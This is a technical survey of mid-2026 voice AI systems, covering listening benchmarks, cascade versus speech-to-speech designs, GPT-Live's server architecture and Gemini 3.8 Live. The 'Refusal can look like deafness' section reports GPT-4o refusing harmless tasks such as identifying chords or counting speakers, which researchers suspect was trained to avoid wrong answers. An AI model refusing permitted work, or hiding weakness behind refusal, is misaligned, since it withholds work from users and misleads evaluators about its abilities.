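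*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested whether eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash (not the Live model), could judge a speaker's tone separately from the wording. A synthesiser spoke 353 tasks in four versions, pairing neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. When the wording was neutral, no model called the frustrated voice frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Human listeners, who heard short excerpts of both voices, were right in 65.3% of their judgments. Seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, but real users are more often mildly annoyed than furious.

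For two open models, Luo and colleagues could also look inside. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to pick the frustrated recording from a pair, where guessing gives 50%:

| Where the classifier read the signal | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 67% | 69% |
| What the language model receives | 63% | 55% |
| Last layer, where the answer begins | 61% | 54% |

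MiMo-Audio, a model from Xiaomi, passes sound through eight codebooks before its language model receives it, and most of the signal of frustration is lost there. Qwen2.5-Omni has no codebook on its input side and keeps more of that signal, but it doesn't report the frustration either. So when a closed model doesn't report annoyance in a voice, its answers alone don't show whether the information was missing from its input tokens or was present but not used. Gemini 3.8 Flash probably receives at least some of this information, because when the wording was also frustrated, the voice's effect on its labels was 13.6 points larger for the most agitated quarter of recordings than for the least agitated quarter.

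Billa found the same pattern in Ultravox. Pitch and loudness were still readable in its last layer, but erasing them lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions in television dialogue by only 3.1 points, while erasing text information reduced that accuracy to zero.

### Audio against its own transcript

Another test, *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), gives a model either a recording of a conversation or its transcript. The conversations have three to eight turns, and 47 people recorded them without a script. The model answers the last turn and passes only if its answer meets every criterion for that conversation. Some answers depend on something that only the audio contains. For instance, if heavy rain is audible in the first turn, later advice on what to wear should take it into account.

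The table compares pass rates on 385 ordinary conversations with those on 67 that contain audio cues or interruptions. The transcripts came from Whisper.

| Model | Ordinary, audio | Ordinary, transcript | Audio cues, audio | Audio cues, transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.6% | 49.9% | 49.3% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 41.6% | 45.7% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
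| GPT-4o (separate audio and text models) | 27.3% | 28.6% | 14.9% | 23.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google says is the basis for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, passed 33 of the 67 special conversations when given audio and 23 when given transcripts. The sample is small, but one would expect a model that uses sound to do better with audio, as this one did.

GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Its audio model passed 10 of these conversations, while its text model passed 16 from transcripts. The audio model may be worse at using a long conversation. Many of the cues are also evidently clear from the words, since GPT-5 passed 24 from transcripts alone.

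Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), who work for the voice company Hume AI, also compared audio with transcripts in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, using human ratings of voice agents' replies. They concluded that some agents with access to audio still relied largely on the transcript.

Billa mixed a babble of voices, as loud as the speaker, into spoken sentences and asked models to classify their sentiment. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 points of accuracy, while a Whisper cascade lost 2.6. This suggests that Gemini didn't rely on a recogniser as robust as Whisper, although a cascade with a weaker recogniser would show the same loss.

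### Refusal can look like deafness

A model trained not to guess people's ages will fail an age test however well it hears. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the October 2024 audio version of GPT-4o on 180 tasks, and it refused almost every request to classify a speaker's age or gender. On three tests of detecting faked audio, it scored 1.57%, 0% and 0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so scores near zero are a sign that the model was refusing to answer.

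The refusals were also inconsistent. Two tasks asked whether two recordings had the same speaker, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one task and answer the other, probably because the instructions were worded differently. A single refused task is therefore very weak evidence about what the model can hear.

Refusal can hide a weakness as well as an ability. GPT-4o declined to identify chords, track a musical beat or count speakers, though none of these tasks seems dangerous. Lin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to decline tasks it would probably get wrong.

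The tasks GPT-4o did accept are better evidence. It outperformed a cascade of Whisper and the text model LLaMA on tasks involving accent, fluency and the stressed syllable in a word, which a transcript mostly omits. OpenAI's own tests provide indirect support, because GPT-4o sometimes copied a user's voice in them. Information about the speaker's identity therefore reached its speech output, even though OpenAI had trained it not to identify speakers.

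Refusal doesn't explain every failure. Bartelds and colleagues tested models on voices with five accents reading passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT-Realtime-2 named the correct accent in at most 1 of 15 runs per voice. It usually named the country in the passage and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording. OpenAI had trained the older GPT-4o to hedge when asked about accents, but that training wouldn't explain confident wrong answers. Qwen3.5-Omni Plus was right in 10 to 13 of 15 runs for three of the voices, so a real-time model can keep information about accent. When older-sounding voices read a small child's lines, GPT-Realtime-2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult's age in 19.

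### What expressive speech can prove

Researchers have tested what the models hear more thoroughly than how they speak. Even tests of spoken replies often score only the words. Big Bench Audio, for example, converts each reply to text before grading it, and Audio MultiChallenge grades the text that accompanies the speech.

The recordings in these experiments show why an expressive voice is weak evidence of a speech-to-speech model. Bartelds and colleagues produced a crying caller by adding the tag "[crying]" to the text they sent to a commercial synthesiser, and Luo and colleagues instructed theirs to sound frustrated. A cascade could do the same if its language model wrote the tags. The table lists the designs that could produce each behaviour.

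| Behaviour | Designs that could produce it |
|---|---|
| Accent, pace or emotion changes on request | Any design whose speech part accepts style instructions, including a cascade |
| Laughter, sighs or crying | The same, if the training of the speech part covered these sounds |
| Singing | A speech-to-speech model whose tokens or decoder can represent melody, or a cascade with a singing synthesiser |
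| The voice drifts during a conversation | A design that takes its voice from audio in the context; a synthesiser with a fixed voice is unlikely to |
| Spoken words differ from the displayed text | Any design, but with different kinds of error |

Even within a speech-to-speech model, it's hard to tell which part produces the speaking style. Much of Kimi-Audio's expressiveness comes from its detokenizer, so GPT-4o's could also come largely from its decoder.

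GPT-4o refused every request from Lin and colleagues to sing from a written score, as expected after OpenAI instructed Advanced Voice Mode not to sing. It did repeat a sentence with a different emotion, but the benchmark could not yet score the result.

Voice drift would be more informative. Moshi's voice depends partly on the audio tokens it has already generated, so a small change can carry over into later speech. If a closed assistant's voice drifted gradually, that would be evidence against a synthesiser with a fixed voice, but not against one that copies a recorded sample.

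Mismatches between text and speech could show which came first. Suppose the screen shows that the last train leaves at 23:50, but the assistant says "twenty-three fifteen". A speech component that works from finished text can make this kind of mistake, and Qwen3-Omni's Talker sometimes misread numbers or skipped words. If a recogniser produced the displayed text from the audio, the errors would probably be words that sound alike or a station name spelled phonetically. A single mismatch proves little, because a recogniser can also get a number wrong, but a large collection from one assistant would be good evidence about where its text comes from.

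### From 92% typed to 66% spoken

The best-known comparison of typed and spoken reasoning is Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). The test has 1,000 problems, such as counting the fruit in a list or working out whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Synthetic voices read them aloud. (Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live wrongly describes it as a test of audio captioning and sound recognition, but the scores there come from Artificial Analysis.)

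GPT-4o's text model answered 92% of the typed problems correctly. The score was 74% with typed questions and spoken answers, and 66% when both were spoken. The score therefore fell 18 points when the model had to speak, and another 8 when it also had to listen. This split is approximate because the typed and spoken scores come from different versions of GPT-4o. A cascade of Whisper, the GPT-4o text model and a speech synthesiser lost very little, which shows that the recordings were clear enough to understand.

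The loss probably occurs because a model can work through a problem at length in writing but has to keep a spoken reply short. Later results support this explanation, since more thinking raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's score by about 25 points. Both thinking settings probably use the same weights, in which case a gap of that size can arise without a difference in weights.

Harder problems produce a larger gap. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) covers 12 voice systems and 2,931 spoken problems. The best text model averaged 54.0% and the best voice system 11.3%. On competition mathematics, a text model scored 74.8% and its voice counterpart 6.1%. Extra thinking time barely helped these systems, though it did help the later Gemini. Even a cascade that paired a powerful text model with a fast model for narration stayed far below the text score. So part of the gap can come from how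 a system is put together, even when a text model does the reasoning.

### What the gap says about shared weights

It's tempting to conclude from such gaps that a company's voice model and text model must be separate networks. Kimi-Audio is a useful check, because its text and audio outputs are known to share most of their layers. In Audio MultiChallenge, all four models that Gosai and colleagues tested with both types of output did worse when they had to speak:

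| Model | Passed, text output | Passed, audio output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio Preview | 25.4% | 23.2% |
| GPT-Realtime | 23.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio Preview | 14.8% | 13.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 13.7% | 10.4% |

*MiMo-Audio* (2025) reports a steeper fall for Kimi-Audio, from 7.07 to 1.01, on another spoken version of the same kind of test, though that version also changed the earlier conversation from text to speech. A model can therefore lose accuracy in speech while using largely the same weights as it does for text. Nor does a small gap show that a system is a single model, since the Whisper cascade, which consists of three separate models, had almost no gap on Big Bench Audio.

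The small drops for OpenAI's models are slight evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-Realtime generate words and sound together. The graders read the accompanying text, so mispronunciation can't account for the lower scores. If a model wrote its answer in the usual way and a separate synthesiser then read it out, switching on the audio wouldn't change the text. But the drop for GPT-Realtime amounts to only 14 of 452 conversations, and OpenAI may have trained its models to give shorter answers when they speak, which would also lower their scores.

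In text, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 26.1% of conversations without thinking and 40.0% with it. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the December 2025 native audio version, which has the same version number, passed 13.9% at minimal thinking and 21.5% at high thinking, roughly half as many in both cases. If Google had attached a speech synthesiser to the ordinary text model, as in a half-cascade, the score should have stayed close to the text score. The native audio model therefore probably generates its replies differently, although changes between releases could account for part of the gap in scores.

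The gap has since narrowed. In March 2026, Google DeepMind listed scores of 36.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with thinking set to high and 34.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Qwen3-Omni, an open model with a thinker-talker design, scored 24.3% on the same test, ahead of both GPT-4o's audio model and the original GPT-Realtime.

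## GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live: the systems of mid-2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI published two posts explaining why it had replaced Advanced Voice Mode. The posts settle some questions about the old system that outsiders had argued over since 2024. They describe the servers behind GPT-Live in more detail than OpenAI had given for any earlier voice product, but contain almost nothing about the model's audio components. Google released Gemini 3.8 Live in September and explained much less.

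### What OpenAI's posts settled about Advanced Voice Mode

Advanced Voice Mode used a single audio model that waited for a separate turn detector. OpenAI confirms that it was neither a cascade, like the original ChatGPT Voice, nor full-duplex, like GPT-Live.

Press reports that call Advanced Voice Mode a cascade are therefore wrong. The mistake is easy to make because ChatGPT kept its cascade, which was still available in July 2026 as Standard Voice Mode, with GPT-5.5 Instant writing the replies. Users could choose among all three designs. OpenAI's later announcement for developers, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), may have added to the confusion. It mostly contrasts GPT-Live with "traditional" chains of models, so a reader could easily assume that GPT-Live replaced such a chain.

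According to OpenAI, Advanced Voice Mode's detector relied on silence, so a short pause or some background noise could end the user's turn. Uberti and Malkani describe the detectors as "tiny models". Both descriptions fit a small network that only distinguishes speech from other sound, plus a timer. That would be close to the simpler detector in the Realtime API, and it suggests that Advanced Voice Mode didn't normally use the API's other detector, which estimates whether the user has finished a thought.

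### One question through GPT-Live

Suppose the traveller opens ChatGPT and asks, "When does the, um, last train leave?" From OpenAI's descriptions, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The traveller taps the Voice button. WebRTC, the standard technology for live calls on the web, normally needs six network round trips before audio can flow. OpenAI's changes cut this to one, which at 50 milliseconds per trip saves a quarter of a second.
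2. Meanwhile, the application server opens a session with a backend model, GPT-5.5 at launch, and has it read the conversation so far.
3. The traveller's audio streams into the voice model, including the pauses.
4. Many times a second, the voice model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. At the "um", it can stay silent or say "mhmm".
5. The answer needs a current timetable, so the voice model delegates the search to GPT-5.5. It can keep talking to the traveller in the meantime.
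6. The result comes back, and the voice model works it into the conversation. If the traveller says "just the direct ones" while it is speaking, the model receives those words immediately.

OpenAI doesn't specify how many decisions "many times a second" means. Moshi, which produces a frame every 80 milliseconds, makes 12.5.

This process only works if the audio arrives on time. OpenAI therefore handles audio separately from tools, delegation and other application work, so a search can run slowly without delaying the audio. OpenAI also rewrote the software that moves the audio, replacing Python with Go. Uberti and Malkani report that the new system delivers frames as smoothly at the 95th percentile, where only 5% of results are worse, as the old system did at the median.

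### Replacing a model in the middle of a call

Most language model servers handle each request separately. They receive the conversation, generate a reply, and can send the next request to a different copy of the model. GPT-Live's servers use stateful inference, in which a running copy of the model, called an instance, keeps the conversation's state in memory and updates it as new audio arrives. The instance doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every audio frame, but the conversation is tied to that instance. OpenAI starts and stops instances as demand changes, so a conversation may outlast the instance it began on.

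OpenAI solves this by preparing a replacement instance while the call continues. The new instance processes the session's context while the old one keeps running, and the system switches over when the new one is ready. If preparation took two seconds, 25 new frames would arrive in that time at Moshi's frame rate, and the replacement would have to process them faster than real time to catch up. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two instances stay in sync, but the replacement presumably also receives the speech that the first is producing, since two instances choosing their own words would soon diverge.

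The same mechanism handles conversations that get too long. A model can only take a limited amount of context into account, and a full-duplex model uses some of it even during silence. When the context nears the limit, the system compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. But the model can't simply continue from the shorter version, because its stored intermediate results were computed from the old one.

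These results are the key-value cache. For each position $i$ in the conversation, every layer $l$ of a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later positions use to look back at it. In simplified form:

$$k_i^{(l)} = W_K^{(l)} h_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad v_i^{(l)} = W_V^{(l)} h_i^{(l-1)}, \qquad h_i^{(l)} = F^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the matrices $W$ are model weights. In the last equation, each hidden state depends on all the earlier positions, so from the second layer upwards, each key and value does too.

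Suppose a conversation fills 10,000 positions, and the system compacts the first 8,000 into 500. The text and audio in the last 2,000 are unchanged, but their stored keys and values still depend on the 8,000 positions that are gone. The model has to process all 2,500 positions to get a consistent cache. Pausing the instance that is talking to do this would cause an audible gap, so OpenAI has the replacement instance do it.

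Moshi has no such step. During long conversations, it drops its oldest cache entries and eventually breaks down, mostly because it loses the first one. GPT-Live's replacement instance starts with a newly computed first entry, so it should avoid that fault. It could still lose details that the compaction leaves out. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the compacted version contains. It might be a written summary, a selection of the original audio tokens or a mixture.

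Before the launch, OpenAI tested GPT-Live by sending a small but growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to both it and Advanced Voice Mode. Users heard only Advanced Voice Mode. The test revealed problems that short load tests had missed, such as memory pressure in long sessions and errors when users disconnected. It also showed that graphics cards weren't the only limit on capacity, because a supporting component became overloaded earlier than expected. OpenAI began to measure capacity by how many sessions it could run with every frame on schedule. The test couldn't show whether GPT-Live was good at conversation, because users were responding to Advanced Voice Mode.

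### Delegation to a text model

A voice model that has to produce sound continuously can't pause for ten seconds to reason, so GPT-Live delegates hard requests to another model and keeps talking. MoshiRAG does much the same when it looks up facts.

The voice model can fill only a short wait before the conversation becomes awkward, so OpenAI tries to keep the whole loop fast. It keeps the backend's session open throughout the call, sends successive requests to the same session where possible, and reuses stored results for the parts of the prompt that haven't changed. It also adjusts the reasoning effort and the maximum length of the answer.

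In ChatGPT, users choose between Instant, Medium and High. OpenAI says Instant uses GPT-5.5 Instant as the backend, while Medium and High use GPT-5.5 Thinking with medium or high effort. There is no indication that the setting also changes the model that speaks. Since September 10, outside developers have also been able to build on GPT-Live-1 and choose the backend. OpenAI suggests its small model Luna for simple tasks such as scheduling and GPT-6 Astra for complex ones, and also allows models from other companies.

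A short code sample in that announcement shows how a developer's program handles a question that GPT-Live-1 delegates to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program inserts the conversation's context into a written prompt for Codex and asks for "two short spoken sentences". It then sends the answer back to GPT-Live-1 as text, labelled with the number of the delegated task.

For difficult questions, this arrangement partly resembles a cascade. GPT-Live can detect the worry in the traveller's voice, but the text model that looks up the trains receives this information only if the written context mentions it. The backend might therefore return the departure time without adding that there is plenty of time to catch the train. GPT-Live can still add reassurance and choose a suitable tone, which a simple text-to-speech engine can't do. The code sample covers one use of the developer interface, and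 ChatGPT may pass more information to its own backend.

### Turning continuous speech back into messages

GPT-Live doesn't work in turns, but ChatGPT displays a conversation as a list of messages, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems also take it as input in that form. The application server therefore has to divide the continuous audio into messages.

According to Uberti and Malkani, the server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, so its words, timing and even speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once one speaker has held the floor long enough. If GPT-Live says "mhmm" during the traveller's question, the server should leave it out and show the question as one message. A longer interjection should usually get its own message.

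The server fragments the history if it finalises messages too early and delays the transcript if it waits too long, so OpenAI keeps two versions. The app shows a speculative one, which it can still correct, while the analytics system records only the final one.

GPT-Live's interface is less reliable evidence of its architecture than the Realtime API's was. In the Realtime API, the messages about turns reflected how the model received its audio. GPT-Live-1 also supports turn detection for developers who want explicit turns, but OpenAI states that the model isn't turn-based, and the server adds the turn boundaries for other software.

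The source of the transcripts is also less clear than it was for the Realtime API, where OpenAI said that a separate recogniser transcribed the user's speech. OpenAI now says that GPT-Live-1 "natively provides" transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. This could mean that the voice model writes both, or only that the service includes them. Developers can also supply keywords for the system to favour. Speech recognisers commonly have this feature, but a voice model could also take such a list from its prompt.

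### Safeguards that act in mid-sentence

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on both the user's input and the model's output during the conversation. If the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show written information about where to get help. In more serious cases, it can end the call.

These checks probably have less time than they did with GPT-4o. A turn-based model generates speech much faster than it is played, so the server could check a sentence before the user heard it. A full-duplex model can't generate speech as far ahead of playback. OpenAI could briefly delay the audio to check it, but that would slow every reply. Some unsafe words may therefore reach the listener before the system can stop them. It isn't clear whether the checks use the audio, the provisional transcript or both.

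GPT-4o occasionally copied its user's voice, which seems to be less of a problem with GPT-Live. OpenAI had people try to make GPT-Live break its rules with the system-level safeguards switched off, and found that it followed the policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. The product still has safeguards against imitation. GPT-Live may have improved because it doesn't depend on a sequence of separate user and assistant turns, which were often truncated or malformed with GPT-4o, or because it was trained better.

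The system card's comparisons with Advanced Voice Mode need some caution because, for one set of tests, OpenAI selected real conversations in which the old models had not given ideal responses. A new model could easily do better on those cases without being safer overall. GPT-Live-1 scored slightly lower in one category, emotional reliance on AI (0.82 against 0.88), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

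### Which scores measure the voice model

OpenAI's main results for GPT-Live-1 look like very large improvements, but several of them mostly measure the backend.

| Test | GPT-Live-1 | Comparison | What the result mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | preferred in 75.7% of comparisons | Advanced Voice Mode | The whole system |
| GPQA (expert-level science questions) | 84.2% | Advanced Voice Mode: 45.3% | GPT-5.5 |
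| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 75.2% | Advanced Voice Mode: 0.7% | GPT-5.5 and its search tools |
| Full-Duplex-Bench | 30 points higher | GPT-Realtime-2.1 | The voice model |

In the preference test, people compared the two systems in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and chose which system they preferred overall. They preferred GPT-Live in 75.7% of comparisons. This is a fairly direct measure of whether the product got better, but the overall preference may also reflect the quality of the answers, which is due in large part to GPT-5.5.

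The BrowseComp score most clearly reflects the backend because, according to the system card, the GPT-Live models had broad access to tools at launch only through the models they delegate to. Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%, so it could hardly do this kind of research, and the gain comes from connecting a voice to a capable search agent. On GPQA, the voice model may answer some questions itself, though OpenAI also states that the GPT-Live models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. A score without delegation would separate the voice model's contribution from the backend's, but the system card's evaluations also ran with delegation.

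The September announcement is more explicit about this. OpenAI ranks GPT-Live-1 first on Tau3, a test of customer-service tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort as the backend. For a test of tool use from hesitant or self-corrected requests, OpenAI used a model called Terra at low effort. It names no backend for the tests of pauses, interruptions, backchannels and reply speed. Those results should depend mostly on the voice model, so they are the best evidence of what the full-duplex design contributes.

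Even the 30-point gain depends on how the benchmark is run. For GPT-Live-1 to lead by 30 points, GPT-Realtime-2.1 can't have scored above 70%. Yet its predecessor, GPT-Realtime-2, scored 95 to 96% on Artificial Analysis' selection of tests from the same benchmark, almost the same as GPT-Live-1. The most likely explanation is that the tests differed. OpenAI included tests with background speech and speech to another person. The older GPT-4o Realtime nearly always failed these because it stopped at almost any voice. If GPT-Realtime-2.1 still stops this readily, these tests would lower its average a lot. Different detector settings could have the same effect.

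OpenAI also quotes an early result from Speak, a language-learning company, that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. This is plausible, since learners pause a lot and silence detectors handle pauses badly, but the result comes from a customer quoted in an announcement, not from a controlled experiment.

### What OpenAI still hasn't disclosed about GPT-Live

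OpenAI's most specific statement about the network is that GPT-Live-1 is "a single model that reasons over incoming and outgoing audio together". This rules out a design in which one model listens, another speaks, and only text passes between them. The posts and the system card leave out most of what Kyutai published about Moshi:

- the number of parameters, for either GPT-Live-1 or the mini version
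- the form in which incoming audio reaches the model, and the frame rate
- the codec or other decoder that produces the outgoing sound
- whether the user and the assistant have separate streams inside the model
- whether the model writes text before or alongside its speech
- which earlier model, if any, OpenAI started from

OpenAI charged for its earlier voice models by the token, so outsiders could work out how many tokens it counted per second of audio. GPT-Live-1 costs a flat $0.05 a minute, with the backend as a separate choice. Charging by the minute makes sense for a model that has to run whether or not anyone is speaking, but it removes one of the few numerical clues to the design.

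### Gemini 3.8 Live: two models on one card

Google announced its new voice models on September 15, 2026, five days after OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) calls them Google's "most advanced live dialogue models yet". The standard model is for fast, inexpensive conversations, and the slower, more capable Extended Thinking is for harder tasks with several steps. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Live And Extended Thinking* (2026) reports that Google put the standard model into Search Live, the voice feature of its search engine, and Extended Thinking into Gemini Live, its consumer assistant.

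Google consistently describes two models, which have separate names in the developer interface and accept different settings. But Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a single card, Gemini 3.8 Audio, for both of them and for two text-to-speech models. The two names could refer to two sets of weights, or to the same weights with different software around them.

According to electrikman.ru's *Gemini 3.8 Live и Extended Thinking* (2026), a Russian report that cites the card, both models are based on Gemini 3 Pro. They accept text, images, audio and video and produce text and audio, with up to 128,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output. (Google updated the card on September 24, so some details may have changed since that report.)

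If this is right, Gemini 3.8 Live has the same base as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Higher version numbers on Google's audio models don't seem to indicate a new base model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), for instance, presents those models as additions to the Gemini 3 series. The improvements in 3.8 Live probably come from further training and from changes to how the system schedules its work.

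The card lists text as an output, but this may refer to the transcript of the audio, which is still the only text Google offers developers.

### Talking while a search or a thought continues

The main change for developers is how the models use tools. If the traveller asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live for the last train and the app had to query a timetable, the model couldn't start its answer until the result arrived. Gemini 3.8 Live calls tools asynchronously by default, so it can keep talking during the search. Developers can have the model interrupt itself to report the result, wait until it has finished speaking, or take note of the result silently. Extended Thinking always works asynchronously and doesn't offer this choice. OpenAI's gpt-realtime had a similar ability in August 2025.

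The two models also reason differently. Google describes the standard model's thinking as "interleaved" and gives developers no control over how much it thinks. Extended Thinking reasons in the background at a low, medium or high level. Meanwhile, it can say something like "Let me check that" and tell the user how the task is going.

Extended Thinking can finish speaking while it is still thinking. In earlier models, the signal that a turn was complete meant that the model had nothing left to do. Google warns that this is no longer true, and has added a second signal that shows whether the interaction is in progress or idle. An app that relies on the old signal might treat the assistant as finished while it is still looking for trains.

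A turn-based model can do all of this without a second model, by thinking while its speech plays. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni generates speech at about 6.5 times real time. At that speed, a three-second remark takes less than half a second to generate, which leaves more than 2.5 seconds for reasoning before the user hears silence. At 200 text tokens a second, that's enough for about 500 tokens. "Interleaved" reasoning could work this way, with one model alternating between thoughts and speech.

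Extended Thinking might instead have a fast part that talks and a slower part that reasons, as GPT-Live does. Its separate signals for speech and work could fit either that design or a single model. OpenAI names the model that GPT-Live delegates to, but Google hasn't described any handover between models.

Google's benchmark results don't settle this. Extended Thinking scored 97.7% on the spoken reasoning test Big Bench Audio, according to ETV Bharat, barely above the 96.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with high thinking. The test has become too easy to be a useful measure of the new design. Google also claims the lead on τ-Voice, a test of spoken customer-service tasks, with 68.6%. Five days earlier, OpenAI had claimed first place on Tau3 for GPT-Live-1 together with GPT-6 Astra. The two companies may have used different versions of the test or compared different sets of systems.

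### Whether Gemini 3.8 Live listens while it speaks

Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* says that while a tool runs, the model continues to "listen, speak, and converse naturally" with the user. In context, this means only that the conversation doesn't stop for the tool. It doesn't show that Gemini is full-duplex, because a model that alternates between listening and speaking would also fit the description.

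The Live API guide describes the same turn-based design as for Google's earlier models, in which a speech detector outside the model ends turns and triggers interruptions. A user's "mhmm" can therefore still stop Gemini, whereas GPT-Live can receive it and keep talking.

According to the guide, an interruption also makes the server discard any pending tool calls. If this is literally true, an "mhmm" at the wrong moment could cancel the timetable search along with the sentence. Google may have written this passage for the older models, which couldn't talk during a tool call. Alibaba's software for Qwen3.8-Omni avoids this problem.

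Gemini 3.8 Live and Extended Thinking are most likely turn-based. Google doesn't claim in its announcement or documentation that either one processes new speech while it is talking, and the documented behaviour doesn't require this ability. Both can reason while they speak, but that doesn't show that they can also hear the user. The guide covers several models at once, however, and Google could be running a more advanced system for its own app.

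In early November, Google's most recent model card for live conversation was still the one for Gemini 3.8 Audio, although its list of model cards also included Gemini 4 Argon, which it had updated in October.

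## Which open design each closed assistant resembles

No open model matches any of the closed assistants in every part that outsiders can check. The evidence is fairly good on timing but poor on how the closed models represent sound, so it makes sense to compare the systems part by part.

In the table, "stated" means the company has said so, "interface" means its developer documentation shows or suggests it, and "measured" means outside tests show or suggest it. "Probably" marks an inference. The Advanced Voice Mode column describes the GPT-4o version. The GPT-Live column describes GPT-Live-1, although LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists a newer generation, GPT-Live-1.1, from October. The Gemini Live column covers the native audio models and assumes the app handles turns as the Live API does.

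| | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live | Gemini Live | Moshi | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio input | Straight to the model, turn by turn (stated); form unknown | Straight to the model, without breaks (stated); form unknown | Straight to the model (stated), turn by turn (interface); form unknown | Codec tokens, without breaks | Continuous vectors, turn by turn | Discrete tokens plus continuous vectors, turn by turn |
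| Audio output | From the same model (stated); codec unknown | From the same model (stated); codec unknown | From the same model (stated); codec unknown | Eight codec tokens per frame | Tokens from one codebook; the decoder adds detail | Tokens from one codebook; the decoder adds detail |
| Text generated alongside speech | Probably (interface) | Probably (interface) | Unknown | Yes, in step with the words | Yes, ahead of the speech | Yes, ahead of the speech |
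| What decides when to speak | Separate turn detector (stated) | The voice model (stated) | Separate turn detector (interface) | The model | Software outside the model | Separate turn detector |
| Where hard reasoning happens | In the voice model (stated) | In a separate text model (stated) | Gemini 3.1: probably in the voice model (interface, measured). Gemini 3.8 Extended Thinking: unknown | In the backbone | In the Thinker | In the shared layers and text head |

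### GPT-Live and Moshi: similar timing, undisclosed tokens

GPT-Live and Moshi both take in sound while they speak, and in both the model itself chooses when to talk. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live*, developers coming from the turn-based Realtime API have to remove the commands that end a turn or trigger a spoken reply. GPT-Live also has no equivalent of the message that marked the end of each reply.

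OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* advises developers to keep sending audio, even silence, if they want the assistant to greet a caller first. Moshi would also need audio input to produce a greeting, because each step of its backbone combines a frame of incoming sound with the frame it last produced, whereas a turn-based model could produce one without any. GPT-Live may work in similar steps, driven by the incoming audio. However, it can keep talking after a developer mutes the input, so either the server supplies silence or the model can run without input.

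Text that a developer adds during a call, up to 500 tokens per update, also reaches the model gradually. OpenAI estimates where each update starts and ends on the session's timeline, confirms the update only when the timeline reaches the estimated end, and warns that the model may respond before it has used the whole update. An ordinary language model would process 500 tokens in one pass, usually in well under a second. Moshi has room for one text token per step, so at 12.5 steps a second it would need 40 seconds. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-Live's rate, and the server might spread out the text for some other reason. Still, this is the best evidence so far that GPT-Live has a text stream in parallel with its audio.

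GPT-Live's transcripts are structured much like Moshi's text stream with the padding removed. OpenAI sends them as fragments with start and end times, such as "What is" for the interval from 1,000 to 1,200 milliseconds, and sends nothing for intervals without text. But GPT-Live also provides these fragments for the user's speech, and Moshi has no text stream for the user. A speech recogniser that runs continuously could also produce them.

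The match is uncertain mainly because all this evidence concerns timing. GPT-Live could alternate short pieces of the user's audio and its own in a single sequence, and developers would see the same messages. It could also take in continuous vectors without an input codec, as SALMONN-omni does. OpenAI mentions "audio tokens" in GPT-Live's context, but it also used that term for GPT-4o without explaining whether the tokens were discrete. Some of the timing may not come from the model. When GPT-Live delegates a task to a developer's own backend, the service can request a spoken acknowledgement after a set delay, according to OpenAI. A well-timed "let me check" may therefore come from a software rule.

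GPT-Live and Moshi also handle long conversations differently. In the developer version, GPT-Live's context holds 128,000 tokens by default. When it is more than 90% full, the server starts a replacement, which receives the original instructions and at most 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, if available, a summary of older ones. Uberti and Malkani had not said what the shortened conversation contains. The history that developers can supply at the start of a session has the same limit and must be text, so the replacement's history is probably text too. If so, the new instance would have a record of what the traveller said earlier but not of how worried the traveller sounded. Moshi keeps the sound of the last four minutes and nothing older.

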